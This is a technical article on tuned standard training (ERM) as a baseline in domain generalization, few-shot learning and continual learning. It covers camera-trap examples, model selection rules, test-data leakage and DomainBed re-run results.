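# Tuned standard training as a baseline for domain generalization, few-shot learning and continual learning

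## Standard training and the three problems it is tested on

In supervised machine learning, a training procedure adjusts a function, usually a neural network, until its outputs match the known answers on a set of labelled examples. The standard procedure, empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average loss over all the training examples. It works well when the model is later used on data of the same kind. Three research fields study cases where later data differ from the training data or where examples are scarce. In domain generalization, the model is applied to data from a source not used in training. In few-shot learning, it has to recognize new classes from a handful of labelled examples each. In continual learning, data arrive in sequence, and training on later tasks tends to ruin performance on earlier ones, an effect called forgetting.

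Researchers in all three fields have developed many specialized methods. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) reviews a hundred articles from a decade of work on domain generalization alone. Papers that introduce a new method usually report a gain over earlier results, but researchers dispute how much of that gain remains when experimenters tune standard training as carefully as the new method.

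Camera traps can illustrate all three problems. A camera trap is a fixed camera that takes a picture when it detects heat or motion. Ecologists put out hundreds of them and need software to name the species in each picture.

### The ERM objective and its guarantee

Write x for a photograph, y for the species in it, f for the function that predicts one from the other, and ℓ for the loss, a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. Given n labelled photographs, ERM picks the f that attains

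min over f of (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), summing over i = 1, …, n.

The ecologist cares about a different quantity, the risk, which is the expected loss on a new photograph from the distribution P that produced the training set. Nobody knows P, so the average loss over the n training examples serves as an estimate of the risk.

Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, set out when this substitution is safe. For two-class problems he gives a bound that holds with probability 1 − η for every function in the class at once:

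true error < training error + √( [h(ln(2n/h) + 1) − ln η] / n ).

Here h is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class of functions is. It is the largest number of points that the class can label in all 2ʰ possible ways. With h = 100 and η = 0.05, the extra term is about 25 percentage points for 10,000 examples and about 3 points for a million. For modern networks h is so large that the bound's numerical value has little use, but its assumption that training and future examples come independently from one fixed distribution still matters.

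The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) raises the question of why a sample from P should be any guide to a different distribution Q. More photographs from P shrink the gap between training error and risk under P, but they don't bring P any closer to Q. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that anyone who uses ERM is assuming that P and Q are the same, without being able to test it.

Training data often come from several domains, which are sources with their own distributions. Here, each camera is a domain. ERM pools the data from all of them. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), which proposes a rival method, writes the pooled objective as a sum of each domain's average loss, weighted in proportion to its number of examples. A camera with 10,000 photographs therefore gets ten times the weight of a camera with 1,000, whether or not it matters ten times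 as much to the ecologist.

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) measured the effect of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is later used on. The study used animal photographs from 20 cameras in the American Southwest. An image classifier trained on photographs from ten of the cameras was tested on new photographs from those ten and on photographs from nine others. The error rate was 19.06 percent at the familiar cameras and 41.04 percent at the new ones. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the error rates to 8.14 and 19.56 percent, but the relative increase from familiar to new cameras became somewhat larger. The overall mix of species was similar at both sets of cameras, so it probably does not explain the higher error at the new ones.

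Those classifiers are old, but newer, large pretrained models have not removed the problem, though they have made it vary more from camera to camera. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested BioCLIP 2, a recent model with broad biological pretraining, on 546 cameras. The model had no site-specific training but was given a list of the species to expect at each camera. Its accuracy exceeded 90 percent at 161 cameras and was between 50 and 80 percent at another 162.

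### Three settings

| Setting | Labelled data in training | Data at test | With camera traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain generalization | Several domains | A new domain, with no data from it beforehand | Train on three cameras, name the animals at a fourth |
| Few-shot learning | Many examples of some classes, then a handful of each new class | Further examples of the new classes | Train on common species, then add a rare one from five photographs |
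| Continual learning | A sequence of tasks, with limited access to earlier ones | All tasks so far | Update every season and still recognize last spring's animals |

**Domain generalization.** An early paper, *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (2013), describes it as transfer learning without any knowledge of the target during training. If training included even unlabelled pictures from the new camera, the problem would be domain adaptation instead. DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's test suite, includes a small test with four of Beery's cameras, holding out each one in turn. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks with natural shifts, includes a larger version with 182 species, more than 200 cameras for training, and entirely different cameras for testing.

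Ordinary training here means pooling the images from the training cameras. One family of alternatives matches features across domains. CORAL aligns the mean and covariance of the network's internal features across cameras. DANN trains a second network to identify the camera from those features, and trains the main network to make that identification fail. This is meant to remove the camera's background from the features too. But if bobcats turn up at only one camera, removing information about the camera also removes some of the evidence for bobcats. Beery and colleagues tried a multi-camera version of the DANN approach and saw no improvement over their baseline.

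Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimization) shifts weight towards the domains with the largest losses. In DomainBed's implementation, each training step multiplies a camera's weight by exp(η × its current loss), then rescales the weights to sum to one. Here η is a step size, unrelated to the η in Vapnik's bound. At the default η of 0.01, if one camera's loss stays one unit above another's, the ratio of its weight to the other's grows by about 1 percent per step, or by a factor of 2.7 over a hundred steps. IRM (invariant risk minimization) is an invariance method designed to learn features for which the same linear classifier is optimal at every camera.

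**Few-shot learning.** Here the data is split by class instead of by camera. *Bag of Tricks for Long-Tail Visual Recognition of Animal Species* (2022) explains that wildlife collections have a long tail, with many images of some species and just a few of others. Models tend to miss the rare species, which are often the ones ecologists most want to find. *A Comprehensive Survey of Challenges and Opportunities of Few-Shot Learning* (2025) lists rare species and medical scans of rare diseases among the field's uses.

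The best-known specialized methods are forms of meta-learning, which trains a model on many small practice tasks that imitate the test, each with a few classes and a few examples per class. MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning) uses these tasks to find starting weights from which a few gradient steps on a handful of photographs produce a good classifier. Prototypical networks take no gradient steps at test time. They average the features of each class's labelled examples into a single point, the prototype, and assign a new photograph to the class with the nearest prototype. The practice tasks shape the features so that this rule works. Standard training has no practice tasks. It fits a single classifier to all the common species with ERM, keeps its features, and fits a new output layer to the few pictures of the rare species.

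**Continual learning.** Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LibContinual*, a software library for comparing continual learning methods, define the goal as one set of weights with low total risk over tasks 1 to T, when the learner at task t has very limited access to data from tasks 1 to t − 1. The learner cannot compute the loss on data it no longer has, so plain ERM minimizes only the current task's loss, and its updates overwrite weights that earlier tasks needed. Camera-trap data changes naturally over time. *Iterative Human and Automated Identification of Wildlife Images* (2021) mentions recolonizing populations, reintroduced animals and invasive species that appear in later seasons.

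This is much easier if the model is given each photograph's task at test time, because it then only has to choose among that task's species. Without that information, and if each task brought new species, the model must tell apart animals that never appeared together in training. Researchers call this second version class-incremental learning.

Weight penalties are one remedy. EWC (elastic weight consolidation) adds a term to the new task's loss that penalizes moving each weight away from its old value, with a larger penalty for weights that mattered more to earlier tasks. Replay stores old examples and mixes them into training on the current task. A third family of methods freezes the shared network and gives each task its own small module. In the class-incremental case, these methods must also work out which module to use, because they aren't told which task a photograph belongs to.

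Standard training in continual learning can mean fine-tuning on only the newest data, which is a weak baseline, or retraining on all the data so far, which is a strong one. The choice can greatly change the result of a comparison. Continual learning researchers usually treat full retraining as an upper bound because it breaks the rule about access to past data, but that rule doesn't apply in every setting. Jeon and colleagues note that ecologists archive their labelled photographs and can use all of them, so the study uses retraining on the full archive as its baseline.

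### What a tuned baseline is

A tuned baseline is ordinary training for which the experimenters searched the settings with the same budget, and the same rule for choosing among them, as for the methods under comparison. Tuning in the broad sense covers the following:

- the network architecture, including any pretraining
- augmentation, meaning random crops, flips and colour changes to the training pictures
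- the learning rate
- regularization, such as weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and dropout (switching off random units during training)
- the length of training

In DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz fixed the architecture and augmentation for all methods on a given dataset and drew 20 random combinations of the other settings for each method and test domain. For the photographic datasets, the learning rates ranged from 0.00001 to about 0.0003. Choosing the best of the 20 combinations is difficult without data from the test domain to score them on.

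The name ERM is a bit loose here, because what recent papers call ERM normally includes techniques such as weight decay. Vapnik treated weight decay as part of a separate principle, structural risk minimization, which limits the function's flexibility as well as its training error. On handwritten and printed postal digits, a network that only minimized training error got 5.1 percent wrong, and the same architecture with a special form of weight decay got 4.1 percent wrong.

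An untuned baseline inflates a new method's apparent gain in two ways. First, the new method comes with improvements unrelated to its central idea. On the four-camera dataset in DomainBed, ERM with a small network (ResNet-18) and no augmentation reached 35.0 percent accuracy on images from unseen cameras, while ERM with a larger network (ResNet-50) and augmentation reached 46.1 percent. A new method built on the second setup and compared with a published figure from the first would start 11 points ahead. This is a realistic worry because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in the preprint of *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, noted that most earlier work on two of the standard datasets had used the smaller network.

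The other way is luck in the search. Suppose accuracy varies across random settings in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, and validation scores track test scores perfectly. The best of 20 draws is then on average about 3.7 points above a single draw, so a method with 20 tries will on average beat a baseline with one try by that much even if the two are equally good. Li and colleagues complain that inconsistent implementations in continual learning likewise make it hard to tell whether a gain comes from the algorithm or the tuning.

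Equal budgets are not perfectly fair either, because DANN has at least eight settings in DomainBed beyond the common ones, so 20 draws cover its space more thinly than ERM's. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that running more than 20 trials made no significant difference to the results. This answers most of the objection for their experiments, but not for every re-run with a small budget.

The camera-trap stream shows how weak a careless baseline can be. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned BioCLIP 2 on all the labelled photographs so far from a camera and tested it on the next time interval. Averaged over 20 cameras, plain fine-tuning scored 53.2 percent, while the same model with no site-specific training scored 75.8 and a better training recipe scored 82.2. A hypothetical new method at 78 percent would beat plain fine-tuning by about 25 points but lose to the better recipe by about 4. Part of that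 recipe goes beyond tuning, since it updates only a small share of the parameters and uses a loss that compensates for rare species. Jeon and colleagues attribute the low score of plain fine-tuning to scarce, imbalanced data and the shift from one interval to the next. Forgetting was not the main cause, because every update had access to the whole archive.

### Kinds of evidence

The most direct evidence comes from re-runs, in which one team tests many methods and a tuned baseline under the same protocol. A re-run can determine whether a method keeps its advantage under equal conditions, but only for the datasets and networks it includes, a limit that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concede for their own negative result. Component tests change one element at a time to find out where the baseline's accuracy comes from.

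Theory is needed to work out what would have to be true of the domains for any method to beat pooling them, because benchmark results can't show this. In constructed tests, the experimenter plants a spurious correlation, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere, so the right answer is known in advance. Such a test can prove that ERM fails in a given case, but it can't show how often that case occurs. Estimating the frequency requires data from real hospitals, cameras and sensors, where nobody designed the shift, so nobody knows exactly what changed.

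## Choosing settings without seeing the test data

After a random search, an experimenter has to pick one of 20 trained models. In ordinary supervised learning, they can pick the model that performs best on a held-out part of the training data, because that part comes from the same distribution as the future data. In domain generalization, they have no sample from Q, the distribution of the future data.

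The experimenter therefore has to assume something about how Q relates to the training domains. Designing a domain generalization method requires the same kind of assumption, and it isn't clear in advance which assumption is right. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that model selection is itself a learning problem. They consider it at least as hard as fitting the model, because any network parameter could be called a hyperparameter. In their view, a method without a selection rule is incomplete, and its designers are responsible for supplying one. Many earlier papers do not describe how the settings were chosen, so the choice may have been based on the test data.

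### Three selection rules

Suppose an ecologist has labelled photographs from cameras A, B and C, wants a classifier for camera D, and has drawn 20 combinations of settings.

To use pooled validation, the ecologist splits each training camera's photographs, for instance 80 to 20, and trains one model per combination of settings on the larger parts. The three smaller parts together form a single validation set, and the ecologist chooses the model with the highest accuracy on it. This assumes that D resembles A, B and C. The theoretical support is a bound on the test-domain error, equal to the training-domain error plus a measure of the divergence between the domains. If that divergence is the same for all 20 models, the model with the lowest training-domain error also has the lowest bound. This reasoning fails if some models rely on a camera's background and others don't, because the divergence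 then differs between models. Pooling also gives more weight to a camera with many photographs, as it does in training.

Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation imitates the real task by scoring each combination of settings on a camera left out of training. The ecologist trains on A and B and scores on C, then repeats this with B and A as the held-out camera. The ecologist picks the combination with the highest average score and retrains it on all three cameras. This method assumes that all the cameras, including D, are drawn from one distribution. It fits the problem better than pooled validation does, but it takes 61 training runs instead of 20. An average over three cameras is also a poor guide to performance on cameras in general, however many photographs each one took, and the best settings for training on two cameras may not be the best for three.

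In oracle selection, the ecologist trains 20 models on A, B and C and keeps the one that does best on a validation sample of labelled photographs from D. This needs no assumption about how D relates to the other cameras, but domain generalization does not allow access to the test domain, and an ecologist with labels from D could train on them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept oracle selection as a valid benchmark, but they allow it for studying methods that have no selection rule yet, provided that researchers disclose it, limit access to the test domain, and never compare the result with a baseline tuned without the oracle. They limit themselves to 20 queries per method, one for each combination of settings, and train every model for the same number of steps so that nobody can pick the checkpoint that happens to score best. Oracle selection gave higher scores than pooled validation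 in DomainBed, though with the query limit it will not necessarily do so in every case.

### The best of n trials

The earlier example of a lucky search assumed that some settings are better than others, but a search can produce an apparent gain even when all settings are equally good. Suppose every configuration has a true accuracy of 80 percent, and measured scores vary around it independently with a standard deviation of 1 point, roughly the sampling error from a test on 1,600 photographs. The expected score is 80 for a single run, about 81.2 for the best of 5 runs, and about 81.9 for the best of 20.

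If researchers report the same score they used to choose settings, the best of 20 trials of a new method will appear to beat a single baseline run by 1.9 points and the best of five baseline runs by 0.7. Running equal numbers of trials does not fully fix this, because selection inflates the reported score more when scores are noisier, which favours less stable methods.

A separate test set removes the bias, because the winning run's luck on the photographs used for selection does not carry over to an independent set. Its expected score on the test set is 80, whether it was the best of 5 runs or the best of 500. The bias returns if a researcher looks at the test score, changes something and tries again, because the test set is then being used for selection.

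DomainBed applies this safeguard even to oracle selection, choosing settings on a smaller part of the test domain's data and reporting accuracy on the larger part. Testing on new photographs from camera D prevents chance success on the selection photographs from inflating the score, but the ecologist has still used labels from camera D to choose the settings. The score of an oracle-selected model is therefore a fair estimate of its accuracy at camera D, but not of the accuracy the ecologist would have achieved without those labels.

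### Leakage of test information in domain generalization

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, measured how much oracle selection raises accuracy on two large image collections, DomainNet and NICO++. They divided the six domains of each into two groups of three, trained on one group and tested on the other. Choosing settings by test accuracy, separately for each test domain, raised average accuracy by 0.07 to 1.26 points compared with choosing them on held-out training data. They selected and reported on the same test scores, so the gap reflects both real information about the domain and luck. It is still large enough to matter, since 1.3 points separate second place from sixth in the older ranking they reproduce.

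When they required one choice of settings to serve all three test domains, the gap shrank by 35 to 79 percent. Some shrinkage was certain, because one shared choice can never have a higher average than the best choice for each domain. The useful finding is how much the gap shrank, which supports their recommendation to test each trained model on several domains.

They also argue that information about the test data reaches the network before any tuning starts. Most domain generalization experiments begin with a network trained to classify ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, and many test domains consist of similar photographs. Yu and colleagues compared two ways of using the pretrained network, both with ordinary ERM. Linear probing trains only the last layer, so it relies heavily on what the network learned from ImageNet. Full fine-tuning updates every layer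 on the training domains.

| Test data | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome (everyday objects), average of four domains | 67.9% | 65.5% |
| PACS, photographs | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| PACS, sketches | 45.9% | 77.1% |
| Terra Incognita (camera traps), average of four cameras | 37.6% | 48.1% |

On OfficeHome, the model that learned less from the training domains did better on new ones. Yu and colleagues infer that its accuracy comes mostly from ImageNet pretraining, and that such a benchmark may therefore reward methods for preserving pretrained features rather than for generalizing from the training domains. Linear probing's advantage was usually larger where the test images were statistically closer to ImageNet.

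However, the comparison does not isolate leakage. Yu and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that fine-tuning can damage good general features, so linear probing could win even if the test domain bore no special resemblance to ImageNet. The camera-trap results also fit their leakage explanation poorly, because fine-tuning beat linear probing by more than 10 points on a dataset they list among those made up of real photographs like ImageNet's.

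Their proposed protocol starts either from random weights or from self-supervised pretraining, which uses images without their labels. Where a dataset has enough domains, it tests each trained model on two of them. They re-ran ten methods this way, trying 10 random combinations of settings for each. With a self-supervised ResNet-50, RSC, a method related to dropout, rose from seventh to second. Fishr and SagNet, both designed to find properties that stay the same across domains, fell from third to eighth and from fourth to ninth. ERM stayed sixth. SWAD, which averages a network's weights during training, ranked first under the old protocol and on both new leaderboards, leading ERM by 2.0 to 3.3 points.

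SWAD's result is more convincing than the changes in rank among the methods below it. With the second self-supervised network, a vision transformer, the methods in second to seventh place were within 0.4 points of each other, so small errors could reorder them. The old and new rankings also differ in more than pretraining. Yu and colleagues took the old scores for SWAD and Fishr from those methods' own papers. For the new runs, they changed the search range for another method, MMD, because its training loss did not fall. MMD then rose from tenth place to fifth with the ResNet-50.

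Their protocol does not suit every purpose. An ecologist choosing software wants the strongest pretrained network available, and Yu and colleagues agree that this is the right choice when accuracy is the goal. Weaker pretraining helps with the narrower question of how much a method gains from its training domains.

### Continual learning: tuning on the whole sequence

In continual learning, researchers most often tune by training on the whole sequence of tasks with each combination of settings. They select the combination that gives the best final model and report that model's accuracy on the same sequence. A deployed learner can't be tuned this way, because it goes through the sequence only once and its settings have to be chosen before the later tasks arrive.

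*Generative replay with feedback connections as a general strategy for continual learning* (2018) says that searching for settings over the whole task sequence violates the rule of visiting each task once, but does it anyway to give competing methods their best chance. *Memory-Efficient Semi-Supervised Continual Learning* (2021) describes a compromise: tuning on only half of the tasks.

*Hyperparameters in Continual Learning* (Cha and Cho, 2024) lists many well-known papers that did not keep separate validation and test sets. These papers reported the best of several test results, and they also chose their settings using data from later tasks. Cha and Cho propose tuning a method on a sequence of tasks built from one dataset, then testing it with the same settings on a sequence built from different data, with the same number of tasks and classes per task. They tried 30 random combinations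 of settings for each method, each on five orderings of the classes, and ran more than 8,000 experiments in total.

On the tuning sequence, newer methods generally beat older ones, as their publications report, but this ranking did not hold on the new sequence. In a ten-task test that used a separate set of 100 ImageNet classes for each sequence, the recent methods FOSTER and MEMO did clearly worse than the older WA, BiC and PODNet. Another recent method, BEEF, failed to train with some random seeds. DER performed well on both sequences, though it enlarges the network for each task. In most runs on smaller datasets, iCaRL, a well-known replay method, did worse than plain replay.

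Using settings chosen on one dataset for another is a demanding test that measures both how well the settings transfer and how good the method is. The paper that introduced REx made a similar suggestion for domain generalization, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark that its validity depends on how closely the datasets are related. But Cha and Cho found the reversal even between two samples of ImageNet classes, which are very closely related.

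Lee, Hellan and colleagues (2024) reached a milder result in *Hyperparameter Selection in Continual Learning*. They applied five tuning rules to five replay methods, and no rule was consistently best. Tuning on the first task alone, which a deployed learner can do, gave accuracy on average 0.6 to 0.9 points lower than tuning on the whole sequence when the tasks were equal in size, and 0.4 points lower when they were not. With 90 combinations of settings and ten tasks, it also takes about 100 single-task training runs instead of 900. Accuracy varied widely from one combination to another, so the small loss was not due to the settings having no effect.

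The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Lee and colleagues tested only methods that replay stored examples, with one to three settings to tune, while the newer methods that did badly in Cha and Cho's tests work differently. Some losses were also larger than the average of under a point. On a dataset of household objects, one replay method fell from 51.9 to 46.1 percent when tuned on the first task, while another rose from 45.1 to 47.1. Even a one-point loss can reverse a ranking when the published margins are small, as Cha and Cho say they were between DER and its successors.

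A third possibility is to retune for every task. Semola, Hurtado and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Hyperparameter Optimization for Continual Learning Scenarios*, report large gains from this. On a sequence made from Tiny ImageNet, simple replay reached 24.4 percent with retuning and 4.5 percent with fixed settings. They originally planned to tune the fixed settings on the first task, but the results table lists them as randomly chosen. The 20-point gain therefore shows that tuning beats not tuning, but not whether retuning beats careful tuning at the start. Lee and colleagues made that comparison and found no consistent benefit from retuning.

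### Few-shot learning: tuning on labels the problem does not allow

Few-shot learning results can rely on labelled data beyond the few examples. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) distinguishes three situations that researchers had all called few-shot learning. In multi-distribution few-shot learning, the learner also has data from many other tasks, as in meta-learning. In tuned few-shot learning, the learner trains on a few examples, but the researchers choose the settings on a large validation set. In true few-shot learning, the researchers have only the few examples for both training and choosing the settings.

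"True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models" tested how much a large validation set had contributed to few-shot results. Nine language models of up to 175 billion parameters completed factual statements, such as a person's birthplace, after seeing five worked examples. Each type of fact had about 12 candidate prompts, and two rules were tested for choosing among them. Leave-one-out cross-validation predicts each example from the other four, while a rule based on minimum description length predicts each example only from those before it. Prompts chosen by either rule were 5 to 7 points less accurate than the best prompt, and closed only 20 to 40 percent of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. Increasing the number of examples to 40 brought no clear improvement.

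They then used 32 examples to choose two settings for ADAPET, at the time the leading few-shot method on the language benchmark SuperGLUE. Of the 16 combinations, the best averaged 77.2 and a random one 73.9. The one chosen by cross-validation averaged 73.0, which is below the published scores of two earlier methods. Part of the gap between 73.0 and 77.2 may be luck, because Perez and colleagues picked the best combination using the same data they used to report its score. Cross-validation also failed to beat a random choice, and this problem doesn't affect that comparison. Sampling error probably explains much of the failure. At 75 percent accuracy, a score from 32 examples has a standard error of nearly 8 points, about the same as the gap between ADAPET's worst and best combinations.

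Perez and colleagues recommend counting validation examples as training examples. A method that trains on 32 labels and tunes its settings on another 1,000 should then be compared with standard training on all 1,032.

The same accounting problem persists in newer work on vision-language models such as CLIP, which match images to written descriptions. *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) reports that leading methods beat a simple baseline only when their settings were adjusted on the target dataset, and that settings chosen on another dataset did not carry over. *LAMP* (2026) measures how much a method that combines predictions from several layers of a network depends on validation data. On a satellite-image task with four training images per class, the method gained 5.3 to 6.7 points over its baseline with the full validation set of 540 images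 per class. With one validation image per class, the selection procedure fell back on the baseline in 19 of 20 cases.

Selecting settings from a handful of examples can sometimes work, though. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is*, studied classifiers that represent each class by a weighted average of its text description and its few labelled images, so only the weight needs setting. Similar published methods often tune this weight on extra labels, sometimes on the test set. Choosing it by leave-one-out validation on the few training images came within 0.9 points of the best weight chosen on the test set, averaged over ten datasets and five networks. One number for a fixed classifier is evidently much easier to choose than a prompt or a stopping point. In the same experiments, two linear classifiers that needed no validation data beat even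 the test-tuned weighted average, by 1.5 and 1.9 points on average.

### Conditions of a fair comparison

These results suggest what a comparison between a new method and a tuned baseline has to satisfy:

- Both start from the same pretrained network and use the same augmentation, unless one of these is the thing under test.
- Both get the same number of trials and the same selection rule, and the researchers publish the search ranges.
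- The rule uses only data that the problem allows, and any labels used for tuning count towards the training budget.
- The reported score comes from data that played no part in selection, ideally from a single evaluation.
- The researchers repeat the whole search, not just the final run. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did this three times, with new settings, initial weights and data splits, so that their error bars include luck in the search.

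A comparison can meet all of these conditions and still favour one side, because a rule applied equally to every method may suit some better than others. Pooled validation selects for accuracy on the training domains, which is what ERM maximizes. An invariance method may have to give up some of that accuracy to do better on new domains. Suppose such a method scores 90 percent at the familiar cameras and 60 percent at a new one with its penalty switched off, and 85 and 70 percent with a strong penalty. Pooled validation picks the version without the penalty, and the method appears no better than ERM.

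Yu and colleagues use pooled validation but concede that it may not be the best way to choose settings. They cite related work on subgroups, where selecting by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy considerably lowered performance. But selecting by worst-group accuracy requires group labels, which some of the methods in question are said not to need.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's requirement that each method come with its own selection rule is a partial answer. If the invariance method's designers can't say how to find the strong penalty without data from the new camera, the ecologist can't find it either and should expect 60 percent accuracy in practice. If they can, the comparison should use their rule, provided that it needs no forbidden data and the baseline may use it too. Oracle results are still useful as a supplement. If a method beats the baseline only under the oracle, it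 may have good settings that a better rule could find. If it loses even under the oracle, after an adequate search, it probably has no such settings.

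## Domain generalization methods re-run under one protocol

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare domain generalization methods under conditions close to these. Their 2021 paper compares ERM with 13 other methods on seven datasets. For every method, they held out each domain in turn and applied all three selection rules to the same search of 20 random hyperparameter combinations. With three repetitions, they trained 58,000 models. Their 2020 preprint covered only nine methods and 45,900 models, and its scores differ somewhat from the final ones.

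Two of the datasets contain artificially altered handwritten digits. In Rotated MNIST, each domain has digits turned by a different angle. In Colored MNIST, the digits' colour predicts the label one way in two domains and the opposite way in the third. The other five datasets contain ordinary images:

- VLCS combines four collections of photographs.
- PACS has photographs, artworks, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes.
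- OfficeHome shows 65 kinds of everyday object in four styles.
- Terra Incognita is the set of pictures from four of Beery's camera traps.
- DomainNet is by far the largest, with nearly 590,000 images of 345 classes in six styles.

### Tuned ERM against published results

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz first compared tuned ERM with the best published result from any method on each of four datasets. ERM had higher accuracy on Rotated MNIST (98.0 percent against 97.2), VLCS (77.5 against 75.9) and OfficeHome (66.5 against 65.5). On PACS it had lower accuracy than RSC, the method related to dropout (85.5 against 87.8). Across the four datasets, ERM averaged 81.9 percent and the best published results averaged 81.6.

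ERM's lead is small, and part of it may come from a change to the data. Earlier versions of Rotated MNIST reused the same 1,000 digits in every domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz instead divided all 70,000 digits among the domains, so that no test digit also appeared in training. This design is sounder, but it also gave ERM more data than its competitors had. Without Rotated MNIST, the averages are 76.5 and 76.4. On the other hand, the comparison favors the competitors, because it uses the best method for each dataset, and no single method achieved all four scores.

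In the re-runs, RSC's accuracy on PACS fell from its published 87.8% to 85.2%, just below ERM. MLDG, which adapts MAML's idea of practice tasks to domains, rose from a published 70.0% to 84.9% once it had the same network and augmentation as the other methods. The published ranking had therefore reflected differences in experimental set-up as much as differences between methods.

### Average accuracy under three selection rules

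The table gives average accuracy over all seven datasets for ERM and seven of the other methods. Mixup trains on blends of two images from different domains, with the labels blended to match. MMD aligns feature distributions across domains, as CORAL does, but measures the distance between them differently.

| Method | Pooled validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6 | 63.2 | 68.7 |
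| CORAL | 67.5 | 65.0 | 69.2 |
| SagNet | 67.2 | 63.6 | 68.7 |
| Mixup | 66.7 | 63.8 | 69.0 |
| DANN | 66.1 | 63.4 | 67.7 |
| IRM | 65.4 | 62.0 | 66.9 |
| Group DRO | 64.8 | 62.7 | 67.9 |
| MMD | 63.3 | 60.7 | 66.9 |

In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's results table, CORAL has the highest average, ahead of ERM by 1.8 points under leave-one-domain-out selection, 0.9 under pooled validation and 0.5 under oracle selection. Their conclusion that no method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three rules therefore holds only for the last two.

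CORAL's 1.8-point lead over ERM is weaker evidence for the method than it looks. Nearly two thirds of the lead comes from the camera traps and Colored MNIST, where scores varied a lot between repetitions. On Colored MNIST, CORAL's standard error was 2.8 points, almost as large as its 3-point lead there. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report that no improvement over ERM was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. With only three repetitions, though, a real difference of a point or two can easily fail to reach significance.

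The one-point limit also depends on which datasets are averaged. Under pooled validation, every method scored about 98 percent on Rotated MNIST, and all but one scored between 51 and 53 on Colored MNIST. These two datasets hardly separate the methods, but they make up two sevenths of the average and so shrink the differences. Over the other five, CORAL averages 64.6 and ERM 63.3, a lead of 1.3 points. CORAL's clearest gain is on OfficeHome, where it scored 68.7 to ERM's 66.5, with a standard error of 0.3 on each. It led there by at least 2 points under all three selection rules. The improvement is probably real, although the three results are not independent because the rules choose from the same search. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz advise practitioners to use either ERM or CORAL, which fits these numbers better than the one-point claim does.

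A single dataset can also distort the average scores of the lowest-ranked methods. On DomainNet, ERM scored 40.9 percent, IRM 33.9, Group DRO 33.3 and MMD 23.4. Leaving DomainNet out cuts IRM's average deficit against ERM from 1.2 points to about a quarter of a point. MMD's standard error on DomainNet was 9.5 points, which suggests that some of its runs failed to train.

The rule for selecting a trained model affected accuracy more than the choice among the better methods. ERM's average accuracy fell 3.4 points when leave-one-domain-out validation replaced pooled validation, and rose 2.1 points when the oracle did. Among the five datasets of ordinary images, the effect was largest on the camera traps, where ERM scored 41.4 percent with leave-one-domain-out, 46.1 with pooled validation and 53.0 with the oracle. SagNet, the best of the 13 rivals there under pooled validation, reached 48.6 percent,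 so choosing better among ERM's trained models would have improved accuracy on this dataset more than switching to any rival.

Even the four-camera average hides large differences. At one camera, Mixup beat ERM by 59.6 to 49.8 percent under pooled validation, and it also led under the other two rules. At another, it trailed slightly, by 33.9 to 35.7 percent. These results don't show which of the two a fifth camera would resemble.

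### Colored MNIST and the case for IRM

With pooled validation, IRM scored 52.0 percent on Colored MNIST and ERM scored 51.5. With the oracle, IRM rose to 67.7 percent and ERM to 57.8. Almost all of the change came from the domain where colour predicts the opposite label. In that domain, IRM rose from 10.2 to 58.5 percent, ERM from 10.0 to 28.7, and VREx, a form of the REx method that penalizes differences in loss between domains, from 10.2 to 55.2.

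Random guessing would score 50 percent in that domain, so a model at 10 percent is relying on colour. IRM's search evidently produced some models that relied on colour much less, but pooled validation did not select them because relying on colour raises accuracy on the training domains. This is a real example of the problem described earlier, where a strong penalty raises accuracy at the new camera but lowers it at the familiar ones.

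Leave-one-domain-out selection mostly made results on Colored MNIST worse. In the reversed domain, IRM averaged 23.1 percent with a standard error of 10.7, so it produced a good model only some of the time. In the two easier domains, ERM fell from about 72 percent to 50, which is chance, probably because only two domains remain for cross-validation once one is held out for testing. If one of the two has reversed colours, a model that learns to follow colour in either domain fails on the other, and a model that has learned nothing scores higher. The drop on this dataset accounts for about 2.1 of the 3.4 points that ERM lost on average under this rule.

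The oracle result shows that IRM can do something ERM cannot easily do, but only with labels from the test domain. Even then, IRM fell well short of the roughly 75 percent that a classifier using only the digit's shape could reach. Averaged over all seven datasets, IRM still trailed ERM under the oracle, 66.9 to 68.7. On DomainNet, IRM did worse with the oracle than with pooled validation (28.0 against 33.9), which is possible because oracle selection may use only the final checkpoint of each run.

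### How much the network and augmentation contribute

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran ERM with ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, each with and without data augmentation, to see what contributed to its accuracy. On average, the larger network added about 3.7 points and augmentation added about 0.5.

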